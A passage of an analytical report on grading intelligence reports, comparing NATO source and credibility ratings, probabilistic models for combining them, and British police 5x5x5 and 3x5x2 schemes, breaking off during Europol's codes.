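Kelly and colleagues, including three of the 2023 researchers, later questioned the finding about consistency because of how the earlier study measured error. The measure tended to give smaller errors when the two answers were close to 0 or 100. Matching grades often get extreme answers, so the measure itself favored A1 and E5.

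The 2025 study used a different measure, the maximum absolute normalized error. It divides the gap between two answers by either the larger answer or 100 minus the smaller answer, whichever gives the bigger error. Suppose an analyst scores an A1 at 94 and later 98, and a C3 at 48 and later 52. The gap is four points in both cases, but the error is about 0.67 for the A1 and 0.08 for the C3.

Error for the A1: 4 / (100 − 94) = 0.67

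Error for the C3: 4 / 52 = 0.08

With this measure, matching grades no longer had an advantage. The analysts in the new experiment were most consistent for mild conflicts such as A3, less consistent for strong conflicts such as A5, and least consistent for the matching grades A1 and E5. The public was also most consistent for mild conflicts, though the only clear difference was between mild and strong conflicts. When Kelly and colleagues applied the new measure to the 2023 data, mild conflicts again had the lowest average error, 0.20, compared with 0.23 for strong conflicts and 0.30 for matching grades.

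The new measure is biased against A1 and E5, which the old one favoured. Kelly and colleagues say that it penalises extreme answers mildly, but in the example the same four-point gap counts more than eight times as much for the A1 as for the C3. So the new results cast doubt on the 2023 finding, but they don't show that matching grades are harder to read consistently.

A fairer comparison uses ratings that people usually place about equally far from the ends of the scale. C3, whose two grades match, should get middling answers, and so should A5 and E1, which each combine a good grade with a bad one. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. This gives the original idea some support, but only from one significant result in a small sample. The 2025 experiments can't add to this evidence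 because they did not include C3.

Both groups were less consistent for A5 and E1 than for milder conflicts such as A3 and C1. If A5 and E1 usually get middling answers, the new measure should have made them look more consistent, so it probably did not create this difference. Conflict may therefore reduce consistency, but only when the two grades are very far apart. A better test would give a large group of readers many ratings with similar average scores and different amounts of conflict.

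Consistency also depends on the reader. Analysts who were more consistent on one kind of rating tended to be more consistent on the others. In Samet's choice task, captains who often followed the number in the first session tended to do so again two weeks later, with a correlation of 0.74.

Even so, a captain could answer one question consistently but contradict those answers on another. According to Kelly and colleagues, in about a third of cases the probabilities a captain assigned did not support that captain's choice between camps, because the two probabilities were equal or the rejected report had the higher one. A reader's interpretation can therefore depend on whether the task is to compare two reports or to judge one.

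### Secrecy and the kind of source

An intelligence report usually has a secrecy marking, such as Top Secret, as well as a rating. The marking describes how much harm disclosure would do, not whether the report is true. Readers could still take a high marking as a sign of quality, since services take great care to protect their best sources.

Mandel and colleagues varied the secrecy marking along with the two grades and found that the marking had no significant effect on how accurate analysts thought the information was. Their sample could have been too small to reveal a slight effect, and analysts handle secret documents every day, so a minister who rarely sees one might react differently. In their 2025 experiments, Kelly and colleagues told every participant that the information was Top Secret, so those results can't show whether the marking matters.

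Readers often also know what kind of source a report came from, such as a radar, an agent or a newspaper. The letter is supposed to cover the source's reliability, but a reader may trust a radar graded B more than an agent graded B. The studies by Samet and by Kelly and colleagues could not show this because they used ratings without the type of source.

*A Reliability Game for Source Factors and Situational Awareness Experimentation*, by de Rosa, Jousselme and De Gloria, describes a game developed at NATO's maritime research centre to study such effects. They note that software increasingly combines sensor data with intelligence, public sources and old records, and needs to allow for the reliability of each. The mathematical tools for this exist, but it is less clear which features of a source affect its reliability, or how much each one affects a person's assessment of a situation. A game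 can give players a situation to assess, as Samet's camps did, while the researchers change what the players know about the source.

### When a source's reliability changes

A reader may have to revise a judgment after learning that a source is better or worse than its letter grade suggested. Two experiments tested how well intelligence analysts do this. The first used few reports and two levels of reliability, and the second used more sources and a five-point scale. Analysts were less likely to change their judgment significantly when they had a lot of information, possibly because they relied on mental shortcuts.

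That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in both the amount of information and the reliability scale. Analysts in the second experiment may have changed their minds less because a small change on a five-point scale seems less important than a switch from reliable to unreliable.

Smaller revisions can also be correct when several other reports support the same conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the patrol boats docked and receives two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If one source turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. With six such reports, losing one still leaves odds of 1,024 to 1, so the probability stays above 99.9%.

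The same reaction would be a serious mistake if most of the reports came from the discredited source, as they did with Curveball. A fair test would therefore compare each analyst's revision with the revision the evidence required, and would include cases in which one person was the source of many of the reports.

The analysts in these experiments were at least told about the change. Someone who reads an old B2 report may not know that the service has since lowered the source to a D. The B was correct when the grader wrote it, and it will stay on the report unless somebody sends a correction to everyone who has a copy.

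## Turning the two grades into a probability

A service could publish a formula so that every reader gets the same probability from a B2. It would first have to decide what each grade measures, because the NATO definitions don't specify this. The letter alone has at least three plausible meanings, and a formula that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

### Three meanings of the letter

Suppose an agent warns that the enemy will attack a border post next week. Before the warning, the reader put the chance of an attack at 5%. The agent's file rates him as 80% reliable, so the reader may conclude that an attack is now 80% likely.

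The 80% might mean that the agent warns of 80% of the attacks that happen. The reader then also needs to know how often he warns when no attack is coming. If he does so in 10% of quiet weeks, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and the odds rule gives:

1/19 × 8 = 8/19, a probability of about 30%

In 1,000 such weeks, the enemy attacks 50 times and the agent warns of 40 of them. He also gives false warnings in 95 of the 950 quiet weeks. Only 40 of his 135 warnings are true, because quiet weeks are much more common.

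The same agent could get very different reliability letters depending on what the grader counts. He warns of 80% of attacks, but only 30% of his warnings are true, which fits NATO's description of a D source. If the grader also counts each week without a warning as a report that no attack is coming, the agent is right in 895 of the 1,000 weeks, which might earn him a B.

Ulicny and colleagues take the letter to mean the share of a source's past statements that were true. They mention JC3IEDM, a data model for exchanging military information, which defines "not usually reliable" as less than 70% accurate. NATO's own description suggests a limit of 50%.

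A share of true reports depends partly on how likely the claims were before the source made them. To find out how much the source added, the grader has to divide that out:

likelihood ratio = odds that the source's past reports were true / odds of those claims before the source reported them

The table applies this to an agent whose past reports were true 80% of the time, assuming his warning about the attack has the same ratio as those reports.

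| Chance of the earlier claims before he reported them | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack after his warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 | 5% |

So 80% is the right answer only if his earlier claims were as improbable as the attack. Ulicny and colleagues similarly point out that a source who correctly places a man in a café gets as much credit as one who correctly reports preparations for an invasion. Their concern is that the invasion report is more important, but it was probably also much harder to guess.

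Finally, the 80% might be the chance that the agent is honest, which is close to how Icard reads the letter. An honest agent can be mistaken and a dishonest one can be right by accident, so the reader would need to know how likely each kind of agent is to send this warning.

Whatever the letter measures, it is the grader's estimate and could be wrong. Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Risk, Trust, and Bias*, a study of computer systems that help staff check identities, call such an estimate "trust" and the actual probability "trustworthiness". They also give a rule for accepting a system's recommendation without checking it:

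probability that it is correct > 1 − (cost of checking / cost of wrongly accepting it)

If wrongly accepting the agent's warning would be four times as bad as checking it, the threshold for accepting it unchecked is 75%. A reader who believes the 80% figure would skip the check, but one who has worked out the 30% figure would send a patrol. The rule leaves out the harm from delay, which could be serious if the patrol takes a week.

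### What the number has to leave out

The two grades fit together well if the number summarises all the other information and the letter shows how much the report adds:

odds after the report = odds from the number × likelihood ratio from the letter

Samet's captains answered roughly as if they combined the grades this way. In their average estimates, replacing an E source with an A source multiplied the odds of an attack by about four or five when the credibility rating was between 2 and 5, and by about eight when it was 1.

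The formula gives the wrong answer if the same evidence affects both terms, or if the reader counts it again. Suppose the grader gives the agent's warning a 4 because the other information implies a 5% chance of an attack. The table shows two ways the error can occur.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece of evidence counts once | 1/19 × 8 | 30% |
| The number already includes the warning | 1/19 × 8 × 8 | 77% |
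| The reader treats "doubtful" as new evidence with a ratio of 1/3 | 1/19 × 8 × 1/3 | 12% |

NATO's labels make the first mistake easy. The credibility number is defined by how the report compares with other information, but a label like "probably true" sounds like a judgment of the claim made after the report has arrived. If a grader reads a warning, decides that an attack is now 30% likely, and chooses a number to match, that number already counts the warning as evidence. The reader then counts it again when applying the reliability letter.

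Confirmation can also lead to double counting. Ulicny and colleagues suggest a rule that would upgrade two independent A2 reports of the same thing to A1. Suppose two independent agents warn of the attack, each with a ratio of 8. The correct probability is 77%. But if each agent's number already reflects the other's warning, a reader might take the odds from one of the numbers and multiply them by the ratios for both letters, which counts one warning twice and gives 96%.

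Another of their sample rules would combine a B2 and an independent B4 for the same claim into a B3, though they add a "perhaps". This seems wrong if both sources say the claim is true, because the second report should make the claim more likely, even if that report looked doubtful on its own. The different numbers probably mean the graders had different files, a problem that Ulicny and colleagues recognise. A commander who receives both ratings needs to know what was in each file, which the average of 2 and 4 does not show.

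To prevent double counting, the number would have to represent only how likely the claim would be if the source had never reported it. The grader would have to leave out the report itself, as well as the source's record and earlier messages. A short list of the reports behind the number would let readers remove any they had already counted.

### Witnesses who may be unreliable

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat a witness's reliability as uncertain and use the report itself to learn about it. In their basic model, a reliable witness always tells the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. The model needs three quantities:

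- *h*, the probability of the claim before the report
- *r*, the probability that the witness is reliable
- *a*, the probability that an unreliable witness would make this report, whether or not it is true

The probability of the claim after the report is:

h × (r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

For the attack, *h* is 0.05. If *r* is 0.7 and *a* is 1/3, the agent warns of 80% of attacks and gives a false warning in 10% of quiet weeks, exactly as before. The formula therefore gives the same 30%. But the model also gives the probability that the agent is reliable, now that he has sent this warning:

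hr / (hr + a(1 − r)) = 0.035 / 0.135, or about 26%

His warning makes the attack more likely but makes him look less reliable. This happens whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, that is, when the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable witness is to make it. If a second, similar agent independently warned of the attack, the probability of an attack would rise to 77%, and the chance that the first agent is reliable would recover to 67%.

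A careful reader should therefore let a report's content affect their judgment of its source. The rule of rating the two separately still makes sense for the grader, because the reader's formula needs the agent's reliability as judged before the warning. If the grader has already lowered it from 70% to 26% because the warning is improbable, applying the formula counts that improbability twice and gives only a 10% chance of an attack.

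The basic model is too simple for many intelligence sources. Honest agents make mistakes, and a double agent does not answer at random. He might warn of an attack at one post because the enemy plans to attack another, so his warning could have a ratio below 1. A grader could add double agents to the model as a third type of witness, but would have to estimate how often they send true and false warnings, which the NATO grades do not show.

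### Leaving part of the question open

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), lets a reader leave some of the weight of evidence undecided. The reader divides a total weight of 1 among "attack", "no attack" and "attack or no attack", and any weight on the last option supports neither answer.

A warning from a perfectly reliable source would put all the weight on "attack". For a less reliable source, the reader discounts the warning by moving part of that weight to the undecided option:

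weight on "attack" = r

weight on "attack or no attack" = 1 − r

If *r* is 0.7, the attack has a "belief" of 0.7 (the weight that supports it) and a "plausibility" of 1 (the weight that does not contradict it). A range of 70% to 100% is strangely high for an event that had a 5% chance before the warning. It is this high because the calculation does not use the 5%.

The reader can add the 5% as separate evidence, with a weight of 0.05 on "attack" and 0.95 on "no attack". Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from the two sets of evidence, drops the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

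attack: 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.05

no attack: 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285

chance of an attack: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.285), or about 15%

This is half of the 30% from the witness model, although *r* is 0.7 in both. Discounting gives the warning a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − *r*), the same as the witness model gives when *a* is 1. In effect, discounting assumes that an unreliable agent would certainly have sent the warning. That is too harsh on this agent, who would have sent it only a third of the time if he were unreliable.

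The theory does handle an F source well. The reader can put all the weight on "attack or no attack" without saying that the two are equally likely. Combining this with the earlier evidence leaves the chance of an attack at 5%, a cautious default when the service knows nothing about the source.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, also has an undecided part but includes the prior probability from the start. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability before any evidence arrives. The probability is:

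belief + base rate × uncertainty

The three parts can come directly from a source's track record. With *t* true reports and *f* false ones:

belief = t / (t + f + 2)

disbelief = f / (t + f + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (t + f + 2)

With a base rate of one half, this gives the same estimates as the uniform prior: 0.86 for the harbour clerk, with 18 true reports out of 20, and 0.75 for a source with two out of two. But it also gives an uncertainty, 0.09 for the clerk and 0.5 for the newer source, which shows that the clerk's estimate rests on more evidence.

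To discount a report, the reader multiplies the source's belief by the reader's trust in the source and treats the rest as uncertainty. If the agent is certain that the attack is coming and the reader's trust in him is 0.7, the belief is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3:

0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.715, or about 72%

This is far above 30%, even though the calculation includes the 5%. The base rate affects only the uncertain part, so it cannot count against the warning. The formula would give the right answer if the reader used the agent's reliability after the warning, which was 26% in the witness model:

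0.26 + 0.05 × 0.74 = 0.30

A reader who only discounts the report will overestimate the chance of an unlikely event. Subjective logic also has a version of Bayes' theorem, which would avoid this mistake.

The NATO number does not fit easily into this scheme, because it records how the report compares with other information. According to Icard, one application to intelligence treats the letter as the collector's assessment of the source, and the number as the source's own assessment of how likely the information is, which is different evidence. If the agent said he was 90% sure, the reader's belief would fall to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. *URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust*, by Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues, uses the term "self-confidence" for credibility as the sensor itself judges it. A separate term is useful because an agent can be very sure of something that contradicts everything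 else in the file.

Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013) argue in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion* that no single formal model for combining beliefs from several reports suits every situation. Suppose two agents warn of the attack, and each warning alone gives a belief of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3. Averaging them leaves the belief at 0.70, subjective logic's method for combining independent evidence gives 0.82, and Dempster's rule gives 0.91. The average is the safest choice if the second agent may have repeated the first, so the reader has to know where the reports came from before choosing a formula.

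### Building a model from NATO's text

Laurence Cholvy and Vincent Nimier, researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tried to make the doctrine precise. Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos (2012) summarise this work in *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* and find three ideas behind the NATO text: how many independent sources support a claim, how reliable those sources are, and whether the reports conflict. A single number has to express both support and conflict, which is why the two cruiser reports fitted levels 1 and 5 at once.

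They also argue that if a 6 means nobody can judge a report's truth, levels 1 to 5 should measure truth, but a 1 measures only confirmation. Another weakness is that the letter describes the source's past use, not present conditions, so a radar with an excellent record would keep its A in a storm that blinds it.

The group's early models worked like a weighted vote, in which each source adds its reliability to the answer it supports. This can go wrong if each weight is the share of yes-or-no questions that a source answered correctly. Two people who toss coins would each have a weight of 0.5, so when they agree they would outvote a source who is right 80% of the time. A weight of log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) would avoid this, because it gives a coin-tosser a weight of zero.

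Besombes, Nimier and Cholvy (2009), in *Information evaluation in fusion using information correlation*, based the evaluation on how pairs of reports relate to each other. In the 2012 version, an operator rates each relation from −1, if one report contradicts the other, to +1, if it fully confirms it. The rating can depend on the direction. Rain last night implies a wet road, but a wet road only suggests rain. Each report starts with its source's reliability as its score, and the model then updates the score from the related reports:

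new score = (1 + average of (related report's score × correlation)) / 2

If the average contains one fully confirming report with a score of 0.8, the new score is 0.9. Adding a second fully confirming report with a score of 0.4 reduces the average to 0.6 and the new score to 0.8. Besombes and colleagues say that confirmation increases the score, but weak confirmation can lower it. Averaging prevents ten copies of a report from counting as strong evidence, but it also prevents reports from ten independent witnesses from doing so. The formula also does not use the 5% chance of an attack, so its result is not a probability.

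In *Information Evaluation in the Military Domain*, Capet and Revault d'Allonnes argue more broadly that the conceptual flaws in the definitions could make it impossible to evaluate information at all. *Quantitative Information Evaluation*, a later chapter of the same book, gives two examples, the supposed independence of the two grades and the neglect of relations between sources who report the same thing. "Impossible" seems too strong, since Samet's captains largely agreed on which ratings were better than others. But the criticism is fair if the aim is to calculate a probability, because the definitions do not specify what to put into the formula.

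French researchers have also proposed scores that use more factors. *An Extension of STANAG2022 for Information Scoring* includes the source's trustworthiness in the credibility calculation, and adds the source's proficiency and the likelihood of the information. This would distinguish a liar from an honest observer who confuses one ship with another, and it makes the prior probability a separate factor. Revault d'Allonnes and Lesot (2014), in *Formalising Information Scoring in a Multivalued Logic Framework*, build up trust by considering one such factor at a time. Their scale has a neutral level and a separate value for cases that nobody can measure, so a reader could tell evenly balanced evidence from no evidence.

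### Icard's logic

Icard proposes a different way to combine the two grades into one score. The number sets a starting score, and the letter then raises or lowers it. Icard uses this order mainly because officers seem to rely more on the number. By Icard's account, the number explained about 77% of the joint ratings' effect on the estimates made by Samet's captains, and the letter about 23%.

The officer begins by listing the possible situations. In Icard's example, a source in a hostile country says the country is building eight nuclear submarines. The officer has two other pieces of information: the country has received eight submarine hulls, and it has decided to buy nuclear reactors. Each of the three statements could be true or false, so there are eight possible situations.

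Next, the officer ranks the situations by plausibility, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If both pieces of information are true, the submarine programme gets a 1. If only the hulls have arrived, it gets a 2, while hulls without a submarine programme get a 4. If neither is true, there is nothing to compare the message with, so the score is 6.

The letter then changes these scores. For situations in which the message is true, an A improves the score by three levels, a B by two and a C by one. A D worsens it by one level and an E by two, and an F leaves it unchanged. For situations in which the message is false, the score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. All scores stay between 1 and 5.

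Suppose the source of the submarine report is graded D. If only the hulls have arrived, the score for a submarine programme goes from 2 to 3 and the score for no programme goes from 4 to 3, so the officer can no longer tell which is more plausible. Icard acknowledges that the update loses this information.

If the starting score is 6, the result depends only on the letter. A gives 1, B gives 2, C gives 3, D gives 4 and E gives 5. One passage in the paper swaps the results for D and E, but the formal definitions and the final table use this order. The table shows the final score for every joint rating.

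| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Adding and subtracting levels could be a reasonable shortcut for Bayes' theorem if each level changed the odds by the same factor. The captains' estimates for the numbers alone roughly fit this, with each level changing the odds by a factor of about 2.5. But Icard's rules put A and E five levels apart, which at that rate would change the odds by a factor of about 100. In the captains' estimates, the difference between A and E changed the odds by a factor of between four and eight.

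Icard's rules therefore give the letter much more influence than the captains did, even though the procedure starts with the number. An A5 scores better than an E1, although the captains thought an attack much more likely after an E1. In the 100 pairs from Samet's choice task, Icard's table favours the better letter 48 times and the better number 20 times, with 32 ties, whereas the captains usually chose the better number.

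The treatment of poor sources is also questionable. If an E source warns of an attack and the service has no other information, the warning gets a 5 and the claim that no attack is coming gets a 1. This would be right for a source who is almost always wrong, since the opposite of what they report is usually true. But a source who only guesses provides no evidence, so the warning should leave the estimated chance of an attack unchanged. An enemy who knew the rule could also hide a real attack by having a known liar announce it.

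The definitions of the starting score do not allow for the number to include the report. They therefore conflict with one possible defence of the penalty, that the number already assumes a report from an average source and the letter only corrects that assumption.

### Should a model copy what officers do?

Icard admits that the sizes of the adjustments "may seem arbitrary", and defends them partly because they fit how people use the scales. Officers treat A, B and C as favourable and D and E as unfavourable, so the first three improve the score and the other two worsen it. This supports the direction, but not the size, of the adjustments as a description of officers' judgments.

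Even a model that fit officers' judgements perfectly would show only how they interpret the grades, not how often a report graded A4 is true. If most officers heard that an agent catches 80% of attacks and concluded that an attack was 80% likely, the model would repeat their mistake. Studies of officers are still useful for designing a scale, because they show which labels people misread and how demanding a procedure someone with little time can manage.

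Icard also doubts that replacing the labels with probabilities would make officers more consistent. In one study Icard cites, officers' estimates for "probable" ranged from 10% to 99%, and those for "improbable" from 0% to 70%. But this is better evidence against using words than against using numbers. Two graders may still disagree about the attack, but if they write 30% and 60%, a reader can see the disagreement, which might have stayed hidden if both had written "possibly true".

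To size the adjustments correctly, a service would have to compare its ratings with what later happened. To calculate a likelihood ratio for warnings from B sources, for example, it would need to count the warnings they sent, the attacks they missed and the quiet weeks in which they rightly gave no warning, but a file of graded reports contains only the warnings.

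## How police forces grade intelligence

British police forces, like NATO, grade the source and the information separately. The police grade for information depends mainly on how the source came to know it, whereas NATO's number depends on how the claim compares with other information. The police also add a third mark, the handling code, which sets out what a recipient may do with the report.

### The 5x5x5 scheme

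The older British scheme, 5x5x5, has five levels each for source, information and handling. Pangea Research's *the 5x5x5 system*, an unsigned online explainer, traces its spread to the National Intelligence Model, a framework for using intelligence in police work. NPIA's *Guidance on the Management of Police Information* (2010) sets out the levels in full. (The NPIA, or National Policing Improvement Agency, wrote national police guidance at the time.)

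That guidance supports a statutory code the Home Secretary issued in 2005, after the inquiry that followed Ian Huntley's murder of Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman. Under the code, forces should record any assessment of a source's reliability where appropriate, and share it with other forces that need the information.

| Letter | Label | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always reliable | Technical evidence such as DNA or fingerprints |
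| B | Mostly reliable | Police officers and some tested informants |
| C | Sometimes reliable | Informants with a mixed record, the media, poor recordings |
| D | Unreliable | People who have routinely been wrong or may be malicious |
| E | Untested | Most members of the public |

| Number | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known to be true without reservation | An officer saw the event |
| 2 | Known personally to the source but not to the person reporting | An informant describes what he saw |
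| 3 | Not known personally to the source but corroborated | An informant repeats a story that other records support |
| 4 | Cannot be judged | An anonymous tip that nobody can check |
| 5 | Suspected to be false | A malicious call |

A police E means much the same as NATO's F. A soldier who read a police E2 by NATO's definitions would think the source had a bad record, when the officer had simply never dealt with that source before.

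### How the source knows

If a harbour clerk reports that two patrol boats docked, the police grade for the information depends partly on how he knows. It is 2 if he saw them himself. If he is repeating a dockhand's story, it is 3 when something corroborates the story and 4 when nothing does. NATO's credibility number could be the same whether he saw the boats or heard about them, because it depends on how the report compares with the rest of the file, which is the same in both cases.

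Unlike NATO's scales, the police grade records whether a source knows something first-hand or heard it from someone else. Second-hand information is weaker evidence. Pangea Research points out that a detective who wants to search a house needs to know whether an informant saw the drugs or only heard about them.

The disadvantage of the police grade is that it often doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true. In the 2010 guidance, the claim in the specimen report is that a named man plans to rob a bank in two days, and it is graded B2. The 2 means that the source has personal knowledge, perhaps from hearing the man describe his plan. The man could be boasting or change his mind, so the grade doesn't mean that the robbery will probably happen. A NATO reader would take the 2 to mean "probably true".

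Pangea Research describes the opposite problem, in which an analyst has good reason to believe a story that fits other reports but can only grade it 4, "cannot be judged", because nobody witnessed or corroborated it.

The guidance also accepts weak corroboration. In its example of a 3, an informant has heard that Michael Brown was seen driving a certain car, and the police computer lists Brown as the car's registered keeper. The record makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm the sighting, because it would be the same if nobody had seen him in the car.

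A separate priority mark helps with unlikely but dangerous claims. The 2010 guidance lets intelligence units rate a report high, medium or low priority, and a risk of death or serious harm ranks highest. A police force could therefore treat a report like the clerk's about mines as urgent without overstating the evidence for it.

### The 3x5x2 scheme

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, sets out the newer scheme in its guidance *Completing an intelligence report*. The scheme has three source grades, five information grades and two handling codes. The source now gets a number (1 for reliable, 2 for untested and 3 for not reliable) and the information gets a letter. The last column below matches the two information scales by their definitions.

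| Letter | Label | Nearest 5x5x5 number |
|---|---|---|
| A | Known directly to the source | 1 or 2 |
| B | Known indirectly to the source but corroborated | 3 |
| C | Known indirectly to the source | 4 |
| D | Not known | 4 |
| E | Suspected to be false | 5 |

"Always reliable" and "mostly reliable" sources are now both graded reliable. "Sometimes reliable" sources now seem to belong with the unreliable ones, because a source must be "generally reliable" to get a 1. An event that an officer saw now gets the same information grade as one that an informant claims to have seen.

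The scheme also separates uncorroborated hearsay (C) from information that nobody can assess (D), such as many anonymous tips. The old scheme graded both as 4.

The guidance is confusing about how to grade new sources. To count as reliable, a source must be competent and have given true intelligence in the past. Under the guidance, staff should record a source who fails either test as "not reliable". A new source has no past intelligence and so can't pass the second test. Under the separate definition of "untested", new sources should get a 2, but an officer who followed the "not reliable" instruction literally would give them a 3.

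The reason for the change is unclear. Neither College of Policing document explains it, and Pangea Research cites no evidence for its claim that the aim was to make grading faster and more consistent for officers under time pressure. Pangea dates the start of the change to around 2016 and formal adoption to 2023. The second date seems too late, because the College's *Intelligence report* (2015), last updated in January 2022, already has the new grades.

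### One tip-off under both schemes

Suppose a café worker who has never spoken to the police before tells an officer that she saw a man called Dean wheel two motorbikes into a lock-up garage on Monday night. Her report is graded E2 under 5x5x5 and 2A under 3x5x2. Both grades mean that the source is untested and has personal knowledge of the information. The table shows how the grades change with the source.

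| Who reports the motorbikes | 5x5x5 | 3x5x2 |
|---|---|---|
| The café worker, who saw them | E2 | 2A |
| The café worker, who heard about them from her cousin | E4 | 2C |
| The same, but a police camera also recorded them | E3 | 2B |
| An anonymous caller who doesn't say how they know | E4 | 2D |
| An officer on patrol, who saw them | B1 | 1A |
| An informant who is mostly right, and saw them | B2 | 1A |
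| An informant who is right half the time, and saw them | C2 | 3A |
| A rival with a history of false allegations, whose story the officer doubts | D5 | 3E |

Under the newer system, the cousin's story and the anonymous call get different grades, but the officer and the good informant get the same one. The informant who is right half the time now gets the same source grade as the rival.

Neither scheme has a special grade for a first-hand report that someone else confirms. If the camera had also recorded what the café worker saw, her report would still be a 2A. Under 5x5x5 an officer might have raised the information grade to 1, though the definition doesn't clearly allow it.

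The café worker might add that the motorbikes are stolen. She saw the bikes, but she may have guessed that they were stolen or heard it from a customer. If the officer writes "Dean is storing stolen motorbikes" and grades the whole report A, the reader will think the worker also has first-hand knowledge of the theft. The College tells staff to separate what a source witnessed from what the source heard from others, so the officer should at least make the distinction clear in the text.

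### Why the handling code travels with the grade

A good grade encourages people to act on a report, which can be dangerous for the source. If the café is the only place with a view of the garage, Dean could work out from a police raid the next morning who had talked. Officers in another force would not know this, so they need the restriction as well as the grade.

The 5x5x5 handling codes mostly specify who may receive a report:

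| Code | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| 1 | UK police and specified law enforcement agencies (the default) |
| 2 | UK organisations that do not prosecute, such as credit card companies |
| 3 | Law enforcement agencies outside the EU |
| 4 | Only the originating force or agency, with reasons and a review period |
| 5 | Recipients who observe the originator's conditions |

In one example of code 5 in the 2010 guidance, an informant reports that a child may be at risk of serious harm. The police can pass the report to social services on condition that staff use it only in a confidential case conference. The grades for source and information do not restrict where the report can be discussed.

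Under 5x5x5, the officer who submitted the report graded the source and the information, but the intelligence unit usually chose the handling code because it could see other relevant reports. A patrol officer might not know, for example, that the suspect was already the target of an undercover operation.

The 3x5x2 scheme has only two codes, P for lawful sharing and C for lawful sharing with conditions. Before sharing a P report, staff ask who wants it, why, what they will do with it and whether there are legal obligations. For a C report, the originator can choose from five conditions:

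- **A1**: recipients may combine the report with other intelligence, but must ask permission before acting on the result.
- **A2**: recipients may take covert action, but should not use the report on its own as evidence or to support an arrest.
- **A3**: recipients may act openly, as the originator specifies.
- **S1**: recipients may remove identifying details and share the report more widely without supervision.
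- **S2**: recipients must consult the originator before doing so.

If every C report has one condition of each type, there are seven ways to handle a report, two more than before, so the "2" in the scheme's name makes handling look simpler than it is. The labels could also confuse a NATO reader, since A1 is NATO's best rating but here means that nobody may act directly on the report.

The organisation that produced a report remains responsible for the risk to its source. If a recipient breaks the conditions, both organisations could be held accountable.

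Grades can expose a source. Staff must not reveal in the text how close the source was to the events, but the information grade can reveal it. If Dean was alone with one friend when he hid a gun, a report of this with information grade A points to the friend or a hidden device. The 2010 guidance warned of a similar problem with the old source grade A. Officers normally used it for technical evidence and the guidance was public, so anyone who saw an A could guess that the police had a device in place. Merging A and B removes that clue, which may be an advantage whether or not it was a reason for the change.

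Protecting a source can also make one source look like several. In another example from the 2010 guidance, a camera records Fred Smith passing a package to John Doe. The guidance suggests splitting this into as many as three reports: the men know each other, Smith passed Doe a package, and they were together at a certain address. An officer in another force might take these as three independent pieces of evidence. The College still allows separate reports where several items on one subject could identify the source.

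The rule for a B is meant to prevent this kind of mistake by requiring independent corroboration from separate intelligence graded A. The unit that holds the original reports can check where they came from, but a recipient who has only the edited versions would have to ask. The rule also has a gap, because an A describes the source's access, not their honesty. An unreliable source who claims to have seen the motorbikes gets a 3A, which would technically be enough to raise the cousin's story from C to B.

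### The January 2026 guidance and older records

On 13 January 2026 the College of Policing published the first full review of its intelligence guidance since 2013. The review kept the same grades and handling codes. The College's *Updated intelligence management APP available* lists a new section on governance, a closer match to the stages of intelligence work and a separate document for analysis, but no change to grading. The public consultation notice, *Updated standards for the management of intelligence across policing* (2025), did not mention grading among its aims either.

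The earlier guidance said officers should consider corroboration before acting on information from an untested source, while the new version says they should try to corroborate the source. The new version also adds short examples, such as an A for something an officer sees on patrol. It no longer includes a matrix showing how much confidence to place in a report, though the College may have moved this elsewhere.

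The new guidance on completing reports doesn't explain how to read old 5x5x5 records. The page it replaced referred staff to separate reference material for this. A careful reader would keep the original grade, note which scheme it belongs to and read it using the old definitions.

Converting the grades by their position in the list would cause errors. The *Intelligence Collection and Analysis Policy Framework* (2019) from HMPPS, the prison and probation service for England and Wales, prints the two schemes together. Pairing the information grades in order would turn an old 2, for something the source saw, into a B, for corroborated hearsay, although its meaning matches an A.

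Some old grades can't be converted without rereading the report. A 4 could be a C or a D. A 3 could be a B, but only if the corroboration meets the newer, stricter rule. The registered keeper in the earlier example might not meet it.

These problems can also arise with new files. The policy HMPPS reissued on 31 July 2025 still describes 5x5x5 as the basis for HMPPS's reporting and adds that "some agencies" have adopted 3x5x2. A police force may therefore receive new prison intelligence with the older grades.

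### Europol's codes

Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, uses four codes for the source and four for the information. They have a firmer legal basis than the British grades, because they are in Article 29 of the regulation that the European Union (2016) adopted to govern the agency. The amended text, European Union (2022), defines them as follows:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: no doubt about the source, or reliable in all instances | 1: accuracy not in doubt |
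| B: reliable in most instances | 2: known personally to the source but not to the official passing it on |
| C: unreliable in most instances | 3: not known personally to the source but corroborated |
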